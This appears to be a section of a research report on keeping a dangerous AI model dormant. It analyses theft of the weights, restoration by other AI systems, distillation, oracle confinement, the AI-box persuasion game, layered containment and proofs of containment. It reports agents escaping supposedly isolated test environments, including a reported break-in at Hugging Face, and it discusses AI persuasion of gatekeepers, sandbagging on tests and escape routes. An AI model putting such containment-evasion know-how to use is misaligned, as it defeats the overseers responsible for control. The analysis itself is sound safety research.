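A lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts interviewed for the RAND study said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, so the victim of a theft in 2025 might not find out until 2028. A thief who had copied the sealed model would have good reason to keep it secret, and the custodian's disk would look unchanged.

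The custodian could do little even if it found out that others had the weights. Barnett writes that when a limited group holds the weights, authorities might be able to stop further spread, but would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had made more copies.

### Another AI system restores it

No one seems to have documented an AI system restarting another system that people had shut down, so the case for worrying about it rests on an argument with several premises. An AI system would need access to the sealed model's weights or influence over someone with access, chips to run the model on, and a reason to restart it. People would also have to be unable to stop it in time.

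The most concrete support for the first premise comes from OpenAI. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's safety document for those models, which warns that AI agents doing research "may also have opportunities to obtain credentials or model weights". OpenAI lists this as a possible threat and did not report that it had happened. Gekker and colleagues also take the possibility seriously. Their experts ranked work on attacks by AI systems against the infrastructure that hosts them as the fifth most cost-effective priority.

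The motive is harder to establish. Häggström imagined a "cousin" of the dangerous model copying it out, presumably because related models might have similar goals. In the forum discussion of the incentive argument, the AI system was looking for allies in a takeover. But an agent could also reactivate the sealed model without caring what happens to it. An agent with a difficult task might come across the more capable model and use it as it would a better piece of software, or a person might tell the agent to use it.

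For a single encrypted copy on a disconnected disk, the argument mostly fails at the first premise. No AI agent can reach the disk over a network, so an agent would have to persuade or deceive the people who guard it. The custodian would then face an insider theft instigated by an AI. The argument is much stronger for a retired model on a company's ordinary servers, where research agents may need only a few more permissions to reach it. It is harder to assume that permission limits would stop them after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

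Restoration by another AI system could also be the hardest to undo. Barnett discusses future systems that could acquire computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He cites a separate RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the world's internet infrastructure, and thinks even these might not be enough.

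### Staff run it by mistake

Someone could accidentally reactivate a dormant AI system by running a copy that the custodian forgot, such as one of the snapshots that developers save during training. This is more likely than someone accidentally decrypting a disk from a vault and loading it onto a rack of chips. A snapshot from just before the end of training would have nearly all the abilities of the finished model, but its name might be only a run number and a date, so someone could run it without knowing what it was.

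Suppose the developer missed a copy when it sealed the model. Four years later, a researcher looking for an old model to compare against finds the file and starts it. Because the model is opaque, she can't tell what it is by inspecting its weights. If the records are gone, the obvious way to find out what it can do is to run it, which is what the custodian was trying to prevent. Unlike a custodian who reopens the vault on purpose, she would take no special precautions.

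The same could happen with models derived from the sealed one. Before the discovery, the developer may have trained it further to make specialised versions for programming or customer service, and these versions, under other names, could also have the dangerous abilities.

There seems to be no documented accident of this kind, and the best defence is routine. In the days after the shutdown, the developer can trace every snapshot of the system and every model derived from it, erase them and keep a list. It can also record a digital fingerprint of each known file and set its machines to reject any file that matches. Neither measure catches a file that nobody listed, and the people who remember where such files might be will eventually leave.

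### Someone builds an equivalent

Running a model is far cheaper than training it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent for having a model generate a thousand tokens, about 750 words. Training also takes thousands of chips, while running a model takes only a few. For now, anyone with only a small cluster who wants the sealed model's abilities has to steal the model, because they can't train an equivalent.

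This barrier falls as researchers find more efficient ways to train. Let N be the number of chips needed today and g the factor by which the computing power needed for a given capability falls each year. If the type of chip and the length of the training run stay the same, the number needed after t years is

N ÷ g^t

The estimates that Barnett cites put g between 3 and 60. For a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today, they give:

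| Years from now | Chips needed if g = 3 | Chips needed if g = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 167 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 3 |
| 3 | 370 | less than 1 |
| 5 | 41 | less than 1 |
| 8 | 2 | less than 1 |

At the slow rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today needs about 41 after five years, which a small company could afford. A run that needs 100,000 chips today reaches that level only about two years later. The fast column soon drops below one chip, which is a good reason not to extrapolate that rate for long. The gap between the two columns is still enormous, and the custodian doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

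The same formula can be used to estimate how long a stolen copy stays valuable to someone with few chips. If the sealed model takes eight chips to run, then after about six and a half years at the slow rate, or 21 months at the fast one, eight chips will also be enough to train an equivalent from scratch. After that, a thief who breaks into the vault avoids having to train a model, but needs at least as many chips as someone who trains one.

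A rival laboratory does not need to wait, because it already has the chips. It may reproduce the dangerous ability unintentionally, as the sealed model's developer did. The seal may therefore keep the ability from rival laboratories for only months, and from small groups for some years.

The exact dates are uncertain. The estimates describe overall capability, and a particular dangerous skill could depend on training data that a builder doesn't have. Governments could also slow progress, though Barnett thinks they would need to restrict some AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months. But AI systems may speed progress up. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has released to the public at its "High" level for the ability to help improve AI. In one of the tests, the model has to shorten the time it takes to train a small language model, and Mowshowitz describes the jump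 in its score as huge.

A builder might also save work through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that someone can do this without permission and end up with similar capabilities but none of the original's safeguards. Even harmless outputs may pass on dangerous skills, since a model trained on another's ordinary programming work may learn things that are also useful for hacking. The sealed model was in public use before anybody noticed the danger, so other people may still have large collections of its answers.

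Such a collection would be more useful if it included the model's private reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering. OpenAI reports that in an internal test, simulated attackers recovered this reasoning 54% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. A model stored before its developer made such improvements would have had only the weaker protection while it was publicly available.

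The custodian would also have more reason to reactivate the sealed model if a rival had a system with the same abilities. Keeping the model switched off would no longer deny the rival those abilities, and the custodian could argue that it needs the model for defence. The case for reactivation therefore gets stronger over the years as rivals catch up, even if the model hasn't changed.

### How the routes differ between the grades of dormancy

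These routes apply to a system that is stored and not running. Running it, even rarely, makes most of them easier and adds another, because the system can then act. Running it affects theft and actions by the system most, and re-creation least, since a rival with enough chips doesn't need anything from the custodian.

| Route | Stored | Intermittently run | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The custodian decides to use it | Someone has to order a restart and assemble the key, software and chips | The custodian only has to extend a run or change its purpose | One instruction is enough |
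| Someone steals the weights | The thief needs the disk and the key, which the custodian can keep apart | The disk and the key come together at every run, with more staff present | The weights are always loaded and ready to use |
| Another AI system restores it | It has to work through people if the only copy is offline | It could influence the staff who schedule runs, or the notes carried between them | It may only need to send the system a message |
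| Staff run it by mistake | The main risk is a forgotten snapshot or descendant | A run could last too long or start with the wrong settings | Someone could give it work, taking it for an ordinary model |
| Someone builds an equivalent | The model produces nothing new to imitate | Any outputs that leave the building could help an imitator | The same, for as long as it produces outputs |
| The system acts by itself | Impossible, because a file computes nothing | Possible during each run | Possible whenever it is computing |

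## How well does isolation hold once the system is run?

A model stored on a disk in a safe produces no output, so its guards only have to keep people away from it. Once the model is running, it writes text that somebody will read. Suppose the custodian of a sealed model runs it for an hour in a locked room, on a machine with no network connection, so that researchers can test it. The researchers still take what it wrote out of the room, if only in memory, and it may change what they do next.

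### The trade-off between usefulness and isolation

Any output that makes a run worthwhile also gives the model a way to affect people. If the custodian blocked all output, even a log of the run, the model could influence nobody. But it also couldn't answer a question, take a test or show an inspector how it behaves, so there would be no reason to run it.

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, which collects more than 50 ideas for containing AI, Turchin (2021) expects a very effectively isolated system to be "rather useless" except for abstract mathematics. Mathematics is an exception because people can check a proof without trusting its author. Most useful answers are harder to check; a vaccine design, for example, can look right on paper and still harm the people who receive it.

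Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, sort containment measures by how much they burden the people working with the system. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) A light measure, such as putting the off-button within reach, is about as much trouble as a new piece of software. A medium one noticeably slows the work or the system. A heavy one severely limits what anyone can do with the system. Their example is allowing it to answer only a few multiple-choice questions, which would stop it from persuading anyone to release it but would also make it much harder to study.

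The custodian of a sealed model can use heavy containment because it has no customers to serve and no product to finish. How much containment is practical depends on why the model is being run. An inspector checking whether the model still refuses a certain request needs only a one-word answer, but a researcher studying how the danger arose needs long transcripts and records of the model's internal calculations. Research is among the best reasons for keeping the model, but it requires more output than almost any other use.

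Nobody needs an idle system's output, so the custodian can block every channel without losing anything. But nobody needs it to be running either, and any gap the custodian has overlooked stays open for as long as the system runs.

### Oracle AI

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle, a confined AI that can only answer questions. Armstrong covered the main arguments in a shorter paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*.

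Armstrong sees two advantages in the design. With good physical confinement, the system could escape only by persuading or tricking people. A safe oracle should also be easier to specify than a safe AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would want different values in an autonomous AI, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

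Most of the weaknesses he finds concern the people outside. An oracle much cleverer than its operators could offer them a world without disease or poverty, work out each person's weak points and exploit rivalries between institutions. It could supply brilliant technology with a hidden trap. It could also, without any deceit, become so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off. That last weakness matters for a system that the custodian means to run rarely, because if the sealed model helped to end one epidemic, people would demand its help in the next, and it would be run more often.

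Armstrong considers several remedies. One is to let the oracle answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". A thousand such answers carry less than 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of ordinary computer text, so the oracle would need much longer to persuade anyone. But people would have to ask more questions to learn anything, and a dishonest "yes" to an important question could do a lot of damage by itself. Restricting the information the oracle receives is less promising, because a very intelligent system could deduce a great deal from the questions, and the people asking them couldn't tell how much they had revealed. Resetting the oracle after each run would prevent some long-term plans. The sealed model's custodian can do this with almost no extra work, provided that it deletes any notes the model wrote.

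He also suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and thoroughly checking a random sample of the answers. The operators should choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it can't behave well only on the questions that will be checked. He thinks a thousand checked answers would give a pretty good estimate of its trustworthiness. If all thousand were correct, the operators could be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. That limit isn't reassuring for a system whose worst error could kill millions.

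Another remedy is to ask several different oracles the same question, with no way for them to communicate. A lie would then work only if they all told the same one. But the custodian of the sealed model has only one model, and copies of it might well all tell the same lie.

Armstrong calls the exercise "generally discouraging". He would use physical confinement in every case but does not think it is enough, and he found the other methods insufficient, problematic or even dangerous. He still considers an oracle safer than an unconfined AI. Yudkowsky is more hostile to oracles. In *Dreams of Friendliness* he argues that a system that is much more powerful than people and lacks their values is very frightening, even if it only "wants to answer questions".

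### The AI-box experiment

Armstrong supports his warnings about persuasion with a role-playing game that Yudkowsky first ran in 2002, as do Babcock and colleagues. One person plays a boxed AI and another plays its gatekeeper, and they chat privately by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, but must keep talking. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to let the AI out, and pays a small sum if the gatekeeper holds out. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

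Yudkowsky played the AI in two games that year, for $10 and $20, against people who had said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Both let him out. *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three later games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could convince them. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. All he has said about his method is that there was no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way".

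Three wins in five games is very little evidence. Even if the gatekeepers had been chosen at random, the result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and these gatekeepers had all sought the contest or publicly taken a side. Both losses were among the three games where the gatekeeper had a lot of money at stake. This is consistent with people resisting better when more depends on it, but three games are too few to establish that. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

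He wanted secrecy so that sceptics couldn't read a transcript and say they would have held out. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument that would work on a trained guard or one that only works in a game.

Games run by other people don't make the answer much clearer. Ruby and Multicore list 26 trials by Justin Corwin in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an overview on a research forum. Corwin approached his own subjects and set no time limit. Ruby and Multicore report that he got out in many of the trials but not all, and they give no count. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage claimed two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and then rewrote the rules because he found Yudkowsky's lacking. The player who wrote *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* lost to a gatekeeper who found the game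 uninteresting.

In the discussion of that last game, a reader objected that a real gatekeeper could take time to think about a proposal and ask other clever people about it. Yudkowsky's rules don't allow this. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. The gatekeeper also has sole power to release the AI and may not consult real friends. These rules make the game too easy for the AI, but other features make it too hard, because a human plays the AI, has a couple of hours instead of years, and may not win by trickery. Nobody knows how far these differences cancel out.

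The game does undermine one argument for boxing, because two people who were sure that no words could persuade them both changed their minds within an evening. A custodian should therefore not rely on its guards' confidence in themselves. Turchin recommends three protections that Yudkowsky's gatekeepers lacked: no single person should have the authority to release an AI, a group should discuss every communication with it, and delays should give people time to think before they act.

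### Containment as a tool for testing

Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a tool for testing, not as a lasting solution. They looked up the security record of the main software products for confining a program to part of a computer. Critical flaws had been discovered in every product in the previous two years, at a rate that suggested many more remained. The researchers thought people could probably find all the flaws that are easy for a human to find, but saw no reason to believe that such products would ever withstand something smarter than a human.

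Cutting off network access is only part of containment. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues also require a container to protect its logs from tampering by the system, so that researchers can see what it actually computed. The container must stop the system automatically if something looks wrong. After each test, operators must be able to restore the hardware to its original condition, with nothing left behind for the next run. No software available at the time met all their requirements. A custodian that runs the sealed model once a year could crudely meet the restoration requirement by destroying the machine after each run.

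A system might try to escape without being hostile or seeking freedom. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AI whose only goal is a high score in a video game. It exploits a bug in the game, then another in the underlying software, and eventually ends up unconfined on a server, because each barrier it broke raised its score.

Their method is also circular, as they admit. Developers test a system to find out whether it is dangerous, but "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe" may themselves be dangerous. Developers can start with weak versions of an ordinary new model and work up, but they can't do this with the sealed model because it is already at full strength.

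### Layers borrowed from nuclear plants

Turchin's answer to unreliable containers is to use many at once. A nuclear reactor has a design that resists a runaway reaction, detectors and rods that shut it down, a concrete building to hold in radioactivity, and empty land around it in case the building fails. He proposes four matching levels for AI:

1. A design that is safe in itself.
2. Limits on the system's abilities and on its capacity to improve itself, with monitoring that stops it at the first sign of a "treacherous turn", the moment when it begins to work against its owners.
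3. Isolation from the outside world.
4. Emergency measures for stopping an AI that has escaped.

If each of four layers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000.

For the sealed model, the first level has already failed, since its training produced something too dangerous to use. The second level is weak. Turchin hopes to catch the treacherous turn because a system can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to, so the decision should be briefly visible. He allows that the window might last only a millisecond, and that most neural networks don't have thoughts an observer can read. If a custodian can count only on isolation and emergency measures, then at the same failure rates both would fail together one time in 100. Emergency measures would also work less well than they do in a nuclear accident, because radioactive contamination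 thins out with distance and time, while an escaped AI could gain resources.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single cause, such as a corrupt employee with access to everything, defeats all four. The chance of total failure is then slightly over 1%, about a hundred times the calculated figure, and adding a fifth or sixth layer that the same employee can open would hardly help. A capable adversary also looks for such causes. Turchin reports a similar objection from Yudkowsky to multiplying probabilities in this way, and adds that a capable enough agent might get through every stage or find a way around them.

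Another of Turchin's calculations shows how misleading the assumption of independence can be. Thirty independent measures that each fail 90% of the time would all fail together only about 4% of the time. It is hard to believe that thirty such weak measures would provide good protection together, and Turchin doesn't rely on this result. He elsewhere puts the chance that a boxing system stops a malevolent AI at something like 10%, and he expects layered defence to work only for systems around human level.

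### A limited number of uses

Turchin's other proposal is to run the system as few times as possible. If each use has a probability p of causing a disaster, and the uses are independent, the chance of getting through n uses without one is

(1 − p)^n

In his example, people consult an oracle 1,000 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each time. The chance of no disaster is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 90%. Other values give:

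| Number of uses | 1 in 10,000 per use | 1 in 1,000 per use | 1 in 100 per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 37% | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

If a custodian had only the two remaining layers, with a 1 in 100 chance of failure at each use, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall to Turchin's 90% after ten uses instead of a thousand. The remaining one-in-ten chance of catastrophe might be worth accepting for a cure for ageing, one of the problems Turchin has in mind, but not for a routine inspection.

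He suggests reducing the number of uses by asking the oracle once for a simpler program that searches for drugs, instead of asking it for a series of drugs. But the answer would then be a long piece of code that somebody will run, which is about the least safe kind of output to accept from an untrusted system.

It is also unclear what counts as one use. For an oracle, it might be one question. For an idle agent in a loop, every pass gives the system another chance to act. A loop that calls the model once a minute makes over 10,000 calls in a week. If each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of a week without one is just over a third. An idle step is presumably much less risky than the answer to a hard question, but even at one in a million per call, the chance of a year without disaster is about 59%. Limiting the number of uses can therefore protect a system that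 is run intermittently, but it does little for one left idling in a loop.

The calculation treats the uses as independent. In one respect this is more reasonable for a stored model than for a human prisoner, because the model remembers nothing between runs unless somebody gives it notes. But the staff do remember, so an answer that changes an operator's mind in March can affect what that operator allows in June. The model might also distinguish ordinary questions from those that offer a real opportunity, in which case 999 harmless answers would be little evidence about the thousandth.

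Dependence between runs doesn't always increase the risk. If the only danger is a flaw in the container that the model would either find on the first run or never find, a safe first run means all later runs are safe too. But to rely on this, the custodian would have to know that there was no other danger.

The calculation also keeps p constant, but in practice staff get used to a system that has never caused trouble, people ask it more ambitious questions, and outsiders discover weaknesses in ageing equipment. If the risk rises steadily from 1 in 10,000 at the first use to 1 in 1,000 at the last, the chance of 1,000 uses without disaster falls from 90% to about 58%. A careful custodian might instead lower the risk by repairing faults as they are found. Turchin expects the probability of failure to grow with time.

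A more basic difficulty is estimating p. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, the custodian would need about 30,000 uses without a disaster, thirty times as many as the plan allows. So any estimate that small has to come from an argument about the system and its container, and that argument may be wrong.

### What operators know about their own seals

In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems from environments their operators had thought were isolated. In one case, in July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's database.

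An agent can reach an outside system only if a path to it exists, so in each case the environment had an opening that the people in charge either didn't know about or believed they had closed. They had full access to their own equipment and good reasons to isolate it properly. When a custodian sincerely tells an overseer that its test room is sealed, the overseer learns what the custodian believes, which may not be true.

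The incidents matter most to a custodian that plans to run the sealed model occasionally, especially on the kind of equipment developers use for ordinary tests. They are weak evidence about offline storage, because the agents involved were running. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tests ran without trouble and how many escapes nobody noticed.

### One inspection and many transfers

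An inspector can search a room and establish that the computer in it has no outside connection at that moment. But the custodian is promising that there will be none until the next inspection, and keeping that promise depends on everything that passes in or out in the meantime. Someone has to bring in the questions, carry out the answers, replace broken parts, and update the software. Each transfer briefly connects the system with the world, through a person or a piece of equipment that has been elsewhere.

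A custodian that runs the sealed model once a month, with only one transfer in and one out each time, makes 720 transfers in thirty years. A custodian that merely stores the model and copies it to a fresh disk every ten years makes about three. A promise of isolation is therefore far harder to keep if the model is run.

Strict rules can make some of these transfers more dangerous by leading people to work around them. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may create unintended connections to a disconnected computer to get round technical problems. They also worry that a container will be usable only up to a point, and that a frustrated researcher will then disable something essential to security. For example, if a custodian allows only handwritten notes out of the room, someone may use a memory stick instead, and the custodian may not find out for years.

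The custodian can keep a log of transfers, destroy any equipment that leaves the room, and require two people to approve each transfer. An annual inspector can then check the log as well as the room, but the log will only contain the transfers that somebody wrote down.

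## Can it be proved that a system will stay contained?

The custodian cannot run the sealed model often enough to show by trial that a disaster is very unlikely. A mathematical proof would not depend on the number of trials, and engineers use such proofs for some critical software, such as programs that schedule trains. But Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that total containment of an AI far cleverer than people is impossible in principle, because nobody can write a program that decides, for every possible program, whether it will do harm. Their argument builds on a proof from the 1930s that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

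### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. A program that prints the numbers from one to ten obviously halts, and one that prints "hello" forever doesn't. Other programs are harder to judge, such as one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, is that no such number exists, so determining whether this program halts would settle the conjecture. Running the program helps only if it stops, because if it is still going after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

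The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose there were a program, Halt(T, I), that always correctly reported whether program T halts on input I. Someone could then write a program called Contrary that reads the text of any program T, uses Halt to check whether T would halt if given its own text as input, and then does the opposite, looping forever if T would halt and halting if T would loop forever. When Contrary is run on its own text, it loops forever if Halt reports that it will halt, and halts if Halt reports that it will loop forever. Halt is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

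### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define a function Harm(R, D), where R is a program and D is its input, which for a powerful AI may include the state of the world. Harm must always finish, returning TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it wouldn't. A second function, Control(R, D), would use the answer to block harmful runs and allow all the others. The proof that nobody can write Harm goes as follows:

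1. Assume that Harm exists and works for every program and input.
2. Take any program T and input I, and run T cut off from the world, so that T itself can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a program, HaltHarm(T, I), that first runs T on I and then, once T has finished, carries out an action that certainly harms people.
4. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to do the harm. If T never halts, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action.
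5. So Harm, applied to HaltHarm, returns TRUE exactly when T halts on I.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing showed that nothing can, so Harm doesn't exist.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

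### Will it ever leave its idle state?

The proof uses harm only to mark that HaltHarm has reached its second step, so almost any other action would work. We can call a program idle as long as it affects nothing outside its own computation. Suppose a function Wake(R, D) could always determine whether a program will ever stop being idle. If HaltHarm sent a single message instead of doing harm, it would stop being idle exactly when T halts, so Wake would also solve the halting problem. Therefore, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stay idle.

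Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses the same construction for a gatekeeper who has to approve programs before they run. His example is a program that is told, in effect, to "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". It is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. He points out that it is easier to prove that the program will open the safe than to prove that it never will. Anyone watching has proof once the program opens the safe, but ten years of inactivity don't prove that it never will.

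It is hard to prove either that a program leaks secrets or that it doesn't. Suppose the gatekeeper runs a program on two different secret memos and compares the published reports. If the reports match so far, they might still differ later. If one run has stopped producing output while the other continues, that could be a leak, or the stopped run could just be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm every leak, and that none can clear every program that doesn't leak. In 1973, Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel through which a program leaks, and he was right, at least about general methods.

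### Proofs about one particular system

These results don't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Every proposed method fails on some program, but that program may differ from method to method and need not be the one in the custodian's vault. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the Babcock papers and is one of the most pessimistic writers on AI control, reads the theorem this way. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he writes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues holds "only for arbitrary programs", and he considers it trivial to verify a program that plays noughts and crosses.

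People can prove things about the particular software on an ordinary laptop, even though the laptop could run any program given enough memory. So a superintelligence's ability to run any program doesn't support the pessimistic reading either. To show that nobody can prove a certain machine safe, you would have to look at what that machine is going to run.

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) proves a related limit by a different method. Any fixed checker that never approves an unsafe system must fail to approve some safe systems once they are complex enough. Hasan suggests requiring a proof for each individual system instead of relying on one checker for all of them. This would be hard for the sealed model's developer, which doesn't understand the model, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

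Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that a general method would rarely fail on typical programs, and that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it. This is less reassuring for a model that might deliberately underperform in tests, because it could be more like the contrived programs than the random ones.

The definition of containment also matters. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some strategy blocks its harmful actions and allows its other actions. A custodian who never switches the machine on prevents all the harm it could do by running, but fails this definition because harmless runs are blocked too. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can avoid the problem by not trying to judge every program. It needs a list that includes every program it must run and none that it must refuse, and it can run or refuse the rest. The sealed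 model's custodian might not have to run anything, in which case the list can be empty.

### Real machines are finite

Turing's result concerns machines with unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n states. If it receives nothing from outside and its next state depends only on the present one, it must halt or repeat a state within 2^n steps, and once it repeats a state it will loop forever. An observer could therefore find out whether it ever halts, or ever leaves its idle state, by watching it for 2^n steps.

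For three bits, that means eight steps. One gigabyte of memory is 8 billion bits, so the number of possible states has about 2.4 billion digits. A question can be decidable in theory and still take far more computation than is feasible.

Even with a short time limit, containment can be hard to prove. Pérez-Acle proves that a limit makes every question about a program's behaviour decidable, but that any checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs. So in the worst case, finding out what the sealed model would do in an hour takes about an hour of running it. The answer also covers only one input. If the model reads text in fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^50 possible inputs of ten fragments.

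*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes that designers build AI systems that always reach a final state within a finite number of steps. Software that caps the length of a model's answers already does this in part. A guaranteed stop removes the uncertainty about halting, but the harmful action in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof also takes a finite time, and a system could do something similar well before reaching the cap.

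Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting an AI to finite machines makes safety decidable only for one fixed configuration at a time. No algorithm can certify a safety property across every possible finite configuration. This limit matters less for a sealed model, because a custodian could specify one file and one machine and never change either. Even then, the calculation may take too long to be practical.

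### Choosing a system that is easy to verify

Designers can write a program so that its safety is easy to prove, rather than trying to prove that an existing program is safe. Verified software is usually made this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, says that people fortunately don't face the task of controlling a highly intelligent machine that somebody hands them. He says such a machine "might as well have arrived from outer space", and that if it were superintelligent, the chance of controlling it would be roughly zero.

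Yampolskiy accepts the objection in theory but doubts that it will matter in practice. He counts about 100 people at safety workshops against more than 10,000 at a leading machine-learning conference, assumes that the safety researchers are ten times as productive, and estimates a chance of at most about 9% that the first general AI will be designed with safety in mind. Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build that system. And a system isn't an arbitrary program in the mathematical sense just because its makers neglected safety, so his estimate doesn't make the theorem apply.

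Alfonseca and colleagues answer instead that restricted programs would be useless for the problems people most want a superintelligence to solve, such as epidemics and climate change. A custodian who wants no work from the system can ignore this. But the sealed model's custodian can no longer choose an easier design, because the model already exists and nobody understands it, which is the position Russell was glad to avoid. The custodian can still choose the software around the model.

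### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy has another argument that doesn't depend on the halting problem. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is. He repeated the comparison in September 2026 on another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), and said he was trying to publish additional proofs.

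*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break the podcast argument into its premises. According to those premises, AI systems will keep learning and eventually modify themselves, while dealing with a changing world and malevolent people. Guaranteeing their safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made with no bugs and keeping it bug-free for a century or more, with no chance to try again after an existential catastrophe. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, particularly for a system that rewrites itself, because such a system could store parts of its code outside itself.

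The comparison with perpetual motion is the weakest part of this argument. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines, but no known law requires every program to fail eventually. The premise about self-modification is stronger. Gumbau Mezquita formalizes it as the claim that no algorithm can tell, from a system's being certified safe now, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Certification can last only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing. He defines such systems as "narrow", though a model with fixed weights can still answer questions on nearly any subject.

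Yampolskiy describes a system that learns and rewrites its code indefinitely. "We don't have static software", he says in a 2024 remark quoted in the essay *designing for perpetual control*.

### Verifying the boundary

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) try to prove properties of the software around an AI system rather than the AI system itself. The program that carries out an AI agent's commands is conventional software, and its designers can keep it simple. If this program provably blocks every forbidden command, nobody has to predict which commands the model will issue.

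The method treats the AI model as a source of arbitrary commands. The surrounding program accepts only a fixed list of action types, such as reading a file or using a named tool, and a written policy specifies which actions may take effect. The proof is about this program and has two parts. The first uses a simplified description of the program to show that the next step obeys the policy whatever action arrives. The second shows that every step in a detailed model of the program matches a step in the simplified description. Since the argument applies to every step, it covers runs of any length, which observation could never do.

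Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, using an interface with four types of action. A proof-checking program confirmed that the framework would read files only inside a designated folder, use only approved tools and stop after a set number of steps. Each path through the software took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check.

If every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface, the proof guarantees that those effects obey the policy, regardless of the model's capabilities or goals. A proof about the intended interface would not have covered the path that OpenAI's agents took into Hugging Face's database.

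The proof also applies only to a formal model of the program, which leaves out timing, hardware faults and flaws in the operating system. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the widely used Linux operating system that had existed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed. They argue that the gap between the model and the real software doesn't widen as AI improves. That seems right, but a more capable AI is more likely to find it.

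The policy can be wrong or empty. The researchers had language models write the formal specifications, and in one trial the specification left the field that recorded a sensitive action blank. The safety condition was then true only because it had nothing to apply to, and the specification still passed all three of the researchers' quality checks. The interface can also permit too much. If one permitted action is "run any command", the proof guarantees very little.

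The method doesn't cover persuasion. If a policy restricts the model to answering "yes" or "no", the proof can show that nothing else gets out, but it can't show that the answer is honest or that the person reading it won't be misled.

### Stored, intermittently run and idle systems

Harm(R, D) concerns what happens when a program runs, so the halting argument doesn't apply while the sealed model is a file that nobody executes. Yampolskiy's argument about changing systems doesn't apply either, because the file will be the same in thirty years. A verified interface would have no commands to block. A theorem about programs can't settle whether somebody will steal the file or decide to start it, because that depends on how people behave and how well the file is secured.

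Intermittent runs start from the same file and can end at a fixed time. It is therefore decidable what happens in a run on a specified machine with specified inputs, though perhaps only by running it. Yampolskiy's argument applies to the extent that the model's notes pass from one run to the next. A verified interface could limit an inspection to a one-word answer, but it would help less with research.

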